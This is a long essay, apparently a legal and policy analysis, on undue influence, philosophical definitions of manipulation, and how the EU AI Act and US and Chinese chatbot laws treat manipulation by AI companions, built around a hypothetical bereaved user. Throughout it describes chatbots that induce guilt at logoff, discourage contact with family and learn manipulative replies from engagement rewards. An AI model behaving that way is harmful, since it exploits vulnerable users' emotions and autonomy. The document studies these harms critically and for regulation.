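In England, the presumption that helps people challenge lifetime gifts does not apply to wills, as Ashfords' *A first look at the recommendations in the Law Commission report 2025* explains. Someone who challenges a will has to prove coercion, often with only circumstantial evidence, after the main witness has died.

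The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) concluded that this makes undue influence too hard to prove. It proposed allowing judges to infer undue influence if the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. They would consider any relationship of influence, the suspected person's conduct in relation to the will, and the circumstances in which the will was made. Whoever wanted to uphold the will would then have to show that it reflected the dead person's free intentions. The Commission gives the recently bereaved as an example of people who may be vulnerable.

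The Law Commission's proposal would change how people prove undue influence in a will, but not what counts as undue influence. Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025) quotes the draft bill, which still requires someone to have overpowered the testator's volition "without convincing the testator's judgment". The article compares the proposal with British Columbia's law, which shifts the burden once a challenger shows that the testator depended on the suspected influencer or that there was potential for domination. That law is easier to satisfy because it does not require grounds for suspecting that anyone used that power.

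The British government has not decided whether to adopt the proposals. In June 2026 the justice minister Sarah Sackman told MPs that it would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). In late November she said that work was "actively progressing", but the government had still not formally responded (Rose, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*, 2026).

Because of the phrase about convincing the judgment, undue influence covers a carer who nags a dying man into disinheriting his son, but not one who persuades him that the son is a thief. English wills law has a separate rule for the second carer, called fraudulent calumny. The court can set the will aside if she knew that the accusations she used to turn him against his son were false, or did not care whether they were true, but not if she honestly believed them.

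### Extending the doctrine to AI

DiPaola and Calo cite the law's extra care over late changes to a will as a model for protecting people whom chatbots make vulnerable. This model is difficult to apply to chatbots because they are not people. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts have generally applied the doctrine of undue influence to relationships between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define.

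The difficulty of establishing an AI system's intent may be smaller than it appears. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law has never treated intent as simply a description of someone's inner state, and that courts should attribute an AI system's conduct to the identifiable people or companies behind it. Undue influence makes this easier because the decision in *Allcard* depended on the sister's lack of freedom, not on any bad intention of the superior's. A court could examine the user's trust and the company's gain without deciding what the chatbot intended.

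Contract law is the most direct route. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) considers an AI system that finds the weak points in a person's decision-making and uses them to get that person to sign a contract. The European Union's ban on some AI manipulation does not apply in the UK, so the contract's validity would depend on English rules about defective consent, data protection and consumer protection. Validity would still be an issue under a ban, because companies might break it and people would still sign.

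*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) would give some users a legal claim before they sign anything. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or lawyer, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Over a decade ago, Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information. Marks thinks the idea failed because users had not delegated any defined task to the platforms or trusted them in the way fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that kind of trust.

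Under Marks's proposal, a court would decide whether a company owes duties to its users. It would consider how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. A company that sells a "therapist" would owe more than a company whose users imagine an authority that the system never claimed. The company deploying the system would owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and the duty of loyalty would forbid it from exploiting users' emotional reliance. It could not use its terms of service to avoid these duties. Marks thinks courts could begin applying them without new legislation.

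Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* starts from attachment rather than delegated tasks. It argues that people experience relationships with chatbots as real even though the chatbot feels nothing, and that this attachment makes them vulnerable to exploitation. Huntington would use family law as a guide because it already deals with attachment and unequal power, but she would not treat chatbots as spouses. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, she says that users feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". Telling users that the chatbot is a machine therefore misses the main danger, which is that they become attached anyway. The article suggests that regulators check whether the design lets users leave, whether the company makes clear that the empathy is artificial, and whether there are safeguards against over-reliance.

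Checking whether users can leave is the most practical of these suggestions, because a tester can say goodbye to an app and record what happens. A duty of loyalty is harder to apply, because a lonely man may want to talk until 3 a.m. and wish the next day at work that he hadn't, and a loyal companion could not serve both wishes. Forbidding the company only from exploiting his loneliness for money would avoid some of this difficulty.

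The remedy is also a problem. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* gives the example of an AI companion that gradually moves a user towards more intolerant political views. There is no contract or gift to cancel, so a finding of undue influence would achieve nothing. A court couldn't undo the end of a friendship either. Fiduciary law helps a little more, because courts can order a disloyal fiduciary to give up its profits even if the other person lost no money, but those profits are a poor measure of what a person loses by falling out with her family.

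Consumer contracts are also usually small. Few people will go to court over a monthly subscription, and it is impractical for a company to send every customer to a solicitor before taking payment. A cheaper substitute would be a waiting period before a large purchase, during which the chatbot sends no messages about the purchase. This would give users time to think, but like the advice in *Thorne*, it might not make a dependent user feel free to refuse.

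### The bereaved woman's yearly plan

Suppose the bereaved woman paid $70 for her yearly plan, later changes her mind about the app, and asks an English court to cancel the plan. Her claim would not fail just because she was happy when she bought it. She could show that she had confided in the chatbot every night and come to depend on it. She had not trusted it with her finances, but *Etridge* also covers the exploitation of vulnerable people.

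She would probably fail at the second step. People who use an app every night often pay for it, so a $70 plan does not call for an explanation. She would still have to prove that the company's messages had improperly pressured her into buying. The messages about loneliness encouraged her to keep talking, but none mentioned the plan. Her case would be much stronger if she had spent $20,000 on virtual gifts for the chatbot, or if it had told her it would forget her unless she paid that night.

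Most of the *Odorizzi* signs are absent too, although she had no adviser and bedtime was arguably a bad time to sell to someone in mourning. The California court cited an earlier case in which relatives persuaded a pregnant widow to sign away her share of her husband's estate a day or two after his funeral. In this case, the woman bought her plan from one seller at some point over four months, and there is no evidence that anyone hurried her.

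California's factors fit better, at least as a guide, since she may be too young for the elder abuse law. Grief, isolation and dependency make her vulnerable, and she had told the chatbot about the death. Its tactics included showing her affection and discouraging contact with her sister. But it had no professional authority, and $70 is a fair price for something she uses every day. Under Marks's approach the price would matter less, because a company that sold the app as a source of comfort and then exploited her reliance on it would be disloyal whatever it charged.

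In the illness variant, her depression could help show that she was vulnerable if it began before she bought the plan, but cancelling the plan would only get her money back. If she bought the plan in the ignored variant, the messages did not cause the purchase, so the contract stands. The doctrine does not cover her lost friendships in any variant, because she dropped her friends without signing anything. If the remarks about her sister had led her to cut the sister out of her will, a court would have a document it could set aside.

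## What manipulation is, and what changes when an AI system does it

The laws described so far each cover some manipulation, but none defines it in general. In 2000 French legislators considered an offence of "mental manipulation" and then dropped the name. Philosophers have tried to define the concept, and many AI researchers have borrowed their definitions.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

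Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons and evidence they can weigh. Someone who is coerced can also reason well, but the coercer has left them no acceptable alternative. A shopkeeper who empties the till at gunpoint, for example, is making a sensible choice.

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as only one kind of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use the truth. For example, a man who wants to stop his friend from flying can tell her about real recent plane crashes.

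A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. For example, a cafeteria manager may put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon may say that an operation has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) finds no agreement on which nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to go at eye level. The entry argues that even if some influence is unavoidable, that doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. It gives the example of a man on a packed train who can't avoid bumping into people, but who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

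Some influence fits none of these categories and still isn't manipulative. For example, people dress up for interviews to make an impression that tells the employer little about them, and few would call that manipulative.

### Four accounts and three cases

Three cases show where the main accounts of manipulation differ:

- In an open guilt trip devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear". He believes she ought to feel extremely guilty. She does, and she cancels the trip.
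- A government puts a photograph of a diseased lung on cigarette packets. The picture is accurate but tells smokers nothing new.
- An editor tells a reporter that she is the best writer on the paper. He means it, but he says it now because he wants her to work on Sunday.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. A warning picture of a lung on a cigarette packet isn't manipulative, because smokers know why it's there. Tegan Cohen's *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts such warnings with a tobacco company that pays influencers to show its products to teenagers, who don't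 realise that anyone is trying to sell them cigarettes.

The guilt trip is the best counterexample to this account. Janice can see exactly what her father is doing, yet it still seems manipulative. Defenders reply that if she could have resisted, he persuaded her with bad reasons, and if she couldn't, he coerced her. Neither description fits well, because "persuaded" is too kind to him and his disappointment isn't the kind of threat that coercion involves. The law of undue influence covers cases in between. In *Odorizzi*, the California court found no duress but let the teacher sue over pressure that nobody had hidden.

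Klenk adds in *(Online) Manipulation* that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and she sees through it, then on this account he hasn't manipulated her, even though the same appeal would have counted as manipulation with a more trusting customer. Effect tests have the same problem. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would solve it, but wouldn't cover the case of Janice's father.

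In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of certain ideals for belief, emotion and attention. Ideally, beliefs are true, emotions suit the situation, and people attend to what matters for the choice. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, the ideals that count are the ones the influencer accepts. On this view, Janice's father is not manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty about a holiday, because he thinks her guilt is appropriate. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, but then somebody has to decide how much guilt is appropriate.

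Noggle's 1996 account also has trouble with open pressure. A boy can nag his mother into buying him a phone without causing her any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) therefore widens the definition to influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes, and it counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake. But the mother may correctly judge that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, in which case she has made no mistake and the new definition doesn't cover the nagging. Noggle and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen debate the new account in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics.

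On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. The manipulator need not hide anything or hope for a mistake. The lung photograph could be manipulative or not, depending on whether officials chose it to make a real danger vivid or only because it cut sales. The job applicant in a good suit is an awkward case, since he may care only about whether the suit works. Klenk can accept that this is manipulation because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and he says the same about parents who steer small children. But his definition is a poor basis for a ban, because it would cover applicants who dress well to get a job.

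*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls a statement or action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. A passer-by who shouts at a man stepping in front of a bus doesn't engage that capacity at all, but he isn't manipulating anyone. Sunstein could answer that a shout is sufficient in an emergency, but the definition would then depend on the word "sufficiently", which is no clearer than "serious" in the laws on distress.

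According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2025 Sunstein doubted that a precise definition could capture the everyday concept of manipulation. He proposed a legal right against certain forms of it, for which an approximate definition would be enough. Sunstein's *Epilogue* (2025) argues that social norms should oppose manipulation in general and that law should do so "in the most egregious cases". Next Big Idea Club's *You're Being Manipulated*, a summary of his book, gives the example of subscriptions that are effortless to start but exhausting to cancel. On this view, the law would not apply to Janice's father, whether or not he is a manipulator.

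| Account | Open guilt trip | Graphic warning | Sincere flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, because Janice sees what her father is doing | No, because its purpose is obvious | Only if the reporter can't easily tell why he is praising her now |
| Faulty mental states (Noggle, 1996) | No, because he thinks her guilt is appropriate | No, if officials think the fear suits the danger | Only if he thinks the praise should have no bearing on her decision |
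| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, according to Klenk | Depends on why officials chose the picture | Yes, if he doesn't care whether praise reveals a reason to work |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2015) | Probably | Debatable, since it appeals to disgust but leaves time to think | Debatable |

Shlomo Cohen thinks no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation. He treats it as a matter of degree that depends on features such as exploitation of someone's vulnerabilities, lack of transparency and unwanted effects. California's factors for undue influence work in much the same way. Both approaches have the drawback that two people can agree about every feature and still disagree about the case.

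### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

An AI system can influence people in ways that nobody planned. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model may pick up manipulative behaviour from the novels and web pages in its training data. Training that rewards users' approval, clicks or viewing time may also favour replies that manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues use four dimensions to describe the possible definitions of AI manipulation.

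The first is *incentive*, which a system has if influencing people would increase its reward during training. If a developer rewards replies that keep users talking, the system has an incentive to make the bereaved woman feel guilty about logging off. Researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's replies, through the user's feelings, to the reward. Finding such a path doesn't prove that the system learned to follow it. An incentive is like a suspiciously large gift in the law of undue influence, in that it requires an explanation but doesn't settle the case.

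A system has *intent*, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a guilt-inducing line that a model produces once at random. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose a tester plays a user who isn't moved by the line about loneliness. If the chatbot switches to criticising her sister, and drops both tactics once she decides to stay, it is behaving like a system with a plan. The legal counterpart to intent in this sense is the levels of fault, from purpose down to negligence. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a model's intent, or on how much of it a definition should require.

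*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this is unreliable, because the question may suggest the answer. It is also unclear how much they need to know for the influence not to be covert. The bereaved woman knows she is talking to a machine, but perhaps not that the company profits from long conversations, and certainly not how training produced a particular reply. The court in *Molko* had an easier task, because the recruiters had lied about a definite fact, the identity of their church.

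Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy but warns that it can fail in cases such as guilt trips. Newer definitions still commonly include it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often describe manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave over several turns of conversation, defines manipulation as covert but includes coercion as an example, even though people usually notice when someone coerces them.

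*Harm* corresponds to the law's effect tests. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, someone has to decide what the woman's life would have been like without the app. She might have seen more of her friends or sat alone every evening. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object that this would make a program that chooses maths exercises manipulative, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

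### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* comes from what a person ends up believing or doing. *Process harm* is damage to her autonomy or the integrity of her thinking, and it comes from how the system influenced her. Even rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, for example if a chatbot gives a father good reasons to cook a nutritious meal that contains something his child is allergic to.

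In law, a diagnosed illness is an outcome harm. The Canadian tort of intimate partner violence addresses something closer to process harm, because it treats the loss of autonomy and dignity as an injury even if no other harm follows. The woman in the illness variant has suffered an outcome harm if the messages caused her depression. In the basic case, she may have suffered only a process harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

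- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making.

Because "likely" is enough, the definition can cover messages that a particular user ignores. It resembles the Scottish domestic abuse offence in this respect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) bases its own definition on this work.

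El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many causes, whereas a developer can change the methods of persuasion its model uses. The researchers' claim that people agree more about process harms is less convincing. People may agree that manipulation is wrong but disagree, as philosophers do, about whether Janice's father is guilty of it. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence and shames a client about his body.

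A process test can also cover influence that most people would welcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of manipulating a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) first asks whether an influence is manipulative, and only then whether it is wrong. This makes manipulative messages easier to count, because coders can label them without agreeing about ethics. But someone still has to make the ethical judgement before banning anything. According to *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), one reason to disapprove of even well-meant manipulation is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than that person does. For the same reason, regulators should hesitate before overruling a woman who says she is happy with her chatbot.

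### An argument from the legal record

The legal record suggests an argument about how to define manipulation by AI:

1. Tests that depend on the victim's feelings have been hard to apply.
2. Influence by AI has the features that made those tests hard to apply.
3. Definitions of AI manipulation should therefore rest mainly on conduct and its context, meaning what the system said, to whom, and what the company knew.

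The disagreements between experts in *Dhaliwal* and between judges in *Police v B* are good evidence that a victim's feelings have been hard to assess.

But not all conduct tests work better, although the argument assumes they do. "Outrageous" is as vague as "serious", and Scottish police have struggled with an offence that requires no proof of distress. Conduct tests are easiest to apply when they name something specific, such as posting an intimate image without consent or sending a message that the sender knows is false. The legal record therefore supports specific descriptions of conduct much more than a general ban on "manipulative" behaviour.

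AI manipulation raises several of the same difficulties as emotional harm. A chatbot user's distress is as private as anyone else's, people react differently to the same message, the effects of small messages add up, and most of the words are lawful. AI makes some of these difficulties worse. Tegan Cohen points out that machine learning can find an individual's weak points and adapt to them without tiring. It can also show each person something different, so people can't easily compare experiences as they can with a trick that every shop uses. El-Sayed and colleagues add that conversations can change someone in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these conversations.

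### Logs and reruns

Developers can have much better evidence than courts. The experts in *Dhaliwal* worked from a diary and relatives' memories, whereas a chatbot company may have a word-for-word record of four months of conversation. The company can also rerun a conversation with one feature changed, while a court cannot test how a husband would have behaved if his wife had been less vulnerable. Suppose the company generates 100 goodnight replies with the woman's messages intact and 100 with every mention of the death removed. If the line about loneliness appears 60 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, the model is responding to her grief.

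Developers can also measure effects on people by giving different users different replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their experiment with goodbyes. Effect tests may therefore be more practical for AI than the legal record suggests.

This objection is partly right, but a rerun shows only what the model would have said, not what the woman would have done. An experiment measures an average effect, so it can't establish whether this woman dropped her friends because of the messages. Researchers also couldn't ethically send four months of isolating messages to bereaved people to find out. Evidence about effects is therefore better used to decide which conduct to forbid than required as proof in every case.

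Keeping the logs also creates a privacy risk. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts about AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. They warn that the records that make errors traceable can become a form of surveillance. Here, those records would contain a grieving woman's most private conversations. They also note that such systems don't behave the same way every time, so a single rerun proves little. And an organisation can't measure compliance until it has explicit criteria for harmful behaviour, so even perfect logs don't remove the need for a definition.

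### Replacing intention

Conduct tests often depend on intention. The sender's purpose helps distinguish a plain break-up text from a cruel one, and a friend's reasons help show whether her warning about a sister is honest. If nobody can say what a chatbot intends, a conduct test may lose the intention element, which protects ordinary speech.

Even among people, manipulation may require less intention than it seems. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to try to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, although she does not consciously intend to.

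*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several substitutes for a model's intention: the designer's intention, the purpose of the product, the user's intention, and the foreseeable effects, as in negligence. The designer's intention covers a product manager who orders guilt-inducing goodbyes, but not a company whose training produced them by accident. The purpose of a companion app, to keep people company, is too general to help. Foreseeable effects cover more cases, because a company that has seen its own test results can't plausibly say the effects surprised it.

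*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on someone's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. The definition doesn't require intention, which avoids arguments about what anyone intended, and it allows for gradual effects. But hardly anyone is fully aware of how a chatbot affects them, so the definition might also cover a tutor that gradually makes a student more confident.

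Based on Klenk's account, an investigator could instead ask a narrower question, which is whether the company, in training and testing the model, gave any weight to whether the model's replies helped users see their own reasons, or only to whether users stayed. The investigator could answer this from the company's reward settings and test reports, without any theory of what the model wants. Outside researchers seldom see those records, so they would have to change the circumstances and observe how the model behaves.

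### Millions of different users

A reasonable person test can miss the people most at risk. Suppose a goodbye message harms one user in 1,000. A reasonable person would hardly object to it, but on an app with five million users it would harm 5,000 people. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that typical reasonable person tests no longer work when a company can aim its material at a specific person at a specific time of day.

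The American forced labour offence partly accounts for differences between victims by referring to a reasonable person "of the same background and in the same circumstances" as the victim. An evaluator could likewise ask how a message would affect a recently bereaved person who uses the app every night, and report results for such users separately instead of averaging them with everyone else's.

Lists of vulnerable groups are not enough to protect people from manipulation. Tegan Cohen criticised the European Commission's draft rules on AI for protecting people because of their age or disability while treating everyone else as not vulnerable. A chatbot can be more flexible than a statute because it can respond differently once a user mentions a death. But a system that detects grief to protect a user could use the same information to exploit them. The developer would have to restrict how the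 system uses it, for example by forbidding it to use a bereavement to prolong a conversation or sell a subscription.

### Correcting a model and punishing a person

A wrongful conviction can put someone in prison for years, so criminal law requires clear notice and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Rewriting an AI system's goodnight message carries no such risk. A developer can act on a suspicion, check the results and reverse the change if it was a mistake. A definition too vague for a criminal statute may therefore be good enough for finding replies to review.

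Mistaken corrections to a model can hurt people. Some Replika users, for example, were distressed when the app's maker ended erotic conversation. A change to a model can reach every user at once, and those who lose something they value have no right to a hearing. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the change on a small group first and asking those users about it, including those who liked the old replies.

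Whether weaker evidence is acceptable also depends on who will use the definition. If legislators copy a developer's working definition into a law with heavy fines, companies facing those fines can fairly demand notice and proof, even though the developer used the definition without either.

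## How laws on AI define manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, including manipulation as the article defines it. A company that violates the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several American states and China have since written rules for companion chatbots. Some of these rules list forbidden techniques, while others do not define manipulation.

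### The European ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, covers companies that sell, supply or use an AI system. To fine one of them, an authority has to establish that:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
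- it does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a shopping assistant learns that a man overspends when he is tired. Late one evening it falsely tells him that some furniture is about to sell out, and he borrows €8,000 to buy it. The false urgency is the technique, the purchase is the changed decision, and the debt is the harm. If the lie had led him to buy a €15 lamp instead, the harm would be too small for the ban to apply. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might still forbid the lie.

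In February 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained the ban in guidelines. These are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Under the guidelines, a material distortion is a substantial one. Authorities should normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they may consider a particular individual if the system personalises its messages. They don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed if a change was likely.

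That last point comes from consumer law and doesn't fully fit the wording of Article 5. The technique must distort people's behaviour, "thereby causing them to take a decision", which suggests that someone must actually have taken one. A company facing a large fine would surely make this argument in court.

### From psychological harm to significant harm

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that were likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. In its 2023 amendments, Parliament also replaced the two types of harm with "significant harm", and the final Act kept that phrase.

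The change extended the ban to financial harm, so the man with the €8,000 debt is protected. But it also narrowed the ban, because psychological harm now counts only if it is significant.

The European Commission defines psychological harm broadly, as adverse effects on mental health or on psychological and emotional wellbeing, so harm can count without a diagnosis. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission admits that psychological harm is harder to measure than other kinds and leaves its severity to be judged case by case.

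The guidelines also accept that harm can accumulate over time without being obvious at first. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected to the 2021 proposal because harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to meet a threshold. The guidelines let an authority consider repeated events together, as prosecutors can in a coercive control case.

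Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The ban can cover the first app, which uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover the second, which has a human-like design that makes users more engaged but does not otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Most real apps probably fall between the two, and the Commission doesn't explain when attachment becomes unhealthy.

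### Intention and lawful persuasion

The European Commission reads "purposefully" loosely, although the word suggests that somebody must have intended to manipulate. A technique qualifies if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aims to do so. Neither the company nor the system has to intend harm. A system can also break the ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it.

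The Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The exemption then depends, much as negligence does, on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

Privacy World (2025), a legal blog, wrote that the provider or deployer must intend to cause significant harm, although the guidelines expressly say that such intent is not required. If specialists can misread such a basic point, a small developer without a legal department is unlikely to do better.

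The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission describes persuasion as being open about its aims, giving people accurate information and helping them evaluate it. Persuasion may appeal to emotion, and ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. But a company manipulates its customers if it secretly reads their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

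The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot control or resist, although the Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert. The ban could therefore apply to an open guilt trip, which is not manipulation under the hidden-influence account.

### Vulnerable people and later amendments

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". An authority must again show a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it need not show an impaired ability to make an informed decision, because the Act treats these groups as already less able to protect themselves.

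The European Commission counts extreme poverty, migration status and even temporary unemployment as such situations. It excludes loneliness on the grounds that anyone can experience it and it is not a specific socio-economic condition. That may be a fair reading of the text, but it leaves out the weakness a companion app is best placed to exploit. A lonely person has to rely on Article 5(1)(a) instead.

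The EU amended the Act in 2026 without removing either ban. The amendment added two more bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They concern AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that make fake nude images of people, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Like New Zealand's offence of posting intimate images without consent, these new bans name specific conduct.

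### Manipulation on a large scale

The EU uses a different definition for the most capable general-purpose models. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet separate duties under the Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess and reduce, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

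The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The manipulation can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code specifically mentions long conversations, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

The ban in Article 5 does not cover persuasion, but the code's definition does. Suppose a model gives 20 million voters honest and unusually convincing arguments for the same party. No voter has a complaint under Article 5, yet the model may have changed the result of an election. Including persuasion makes sense in a code under which developers assess a risk, but the same definition would be alarming as the basis for fines. The code is also of little help to one woman who has lost her friends, unless the same thing is happening to a great many people.

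### American chatbot laws

American states have mostly avoided a general definition. Their laws, and the Chinese rules, differ in what triggers them:

| Law | What triggers it | Users covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 (2025) | An intention to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Offering a companion chatbot, which brings duties of disclosure and crisis response | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors | January 2026 |
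| Washington, HB 2225 (2026) | Listed engagement techniques | Minors | January 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 (2026) | Simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence | Minors | January 2027 |
| China, interim measures (2026) | Induced dependence, emotional manipulation or obstructing a user who wants to leave | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | July 2026 |

The Texas provision is much narrower than its heading, "Manipulation of human behavior". It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime. Companies can easily tell what it forbids, and hardly any would want to do it. Suppose a chatbot learns that agreeing with users keeps them talking, and then agrees with a teenager that his life is hopeless. To show that the company broke this law, the state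 would have to prove that the company aimed to encourage self-harm.

California's law requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and must suggest a break every three hours to users they know are minors. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that, unlike Washington's and Oregon's laws, California's does not ban manipulative techniques. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use an app more, but legislators removed that restriction. Officials can easily check whether a company meets the remaining duties, but a company can meet them all and still regularly make users feel guilty.

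Washington legislators tried to describe the wrongful conduct itself. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if they know that a user is under 18 or if the chatbot is directed at minors. The law gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
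- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic relationship;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account;
- output designed to isolate the user from friends or family, or to make the user rely only on the chatbot for emotional support;
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults;
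- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the user needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them.

The fourth item is the most precise because a tester can say goodbye to an app and check the reply, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit, without asking how anyone felt. Other items are harder to test. "Excessive" praise is a matter of opinion, and a tester may not be able to tell what a reply was "designed" to do if the model learned it in training.

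The first item may be too broad. If a 15-year-old describes a terrible day at school and the chatbot replies "come and talk to me if tomorrow is as bad", it is prompting her to return for emotional support, but many parents would be glad she heard that. The list also only gives examples. The general definition covers techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship", so a company can't assume that anything missing from the list is allowed.

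As first introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* would have required companies to prohibit these techniques outright. The final standard of "reasonable measures" is fairer to companies, which cannot control every sentence a model produces, but what counts as reasonable is open to dispute. For example, if a company tests a model's replies to 10,000 goodbyes and finds 20 that induce guilt, it is not yet clear whether the company has done enough.

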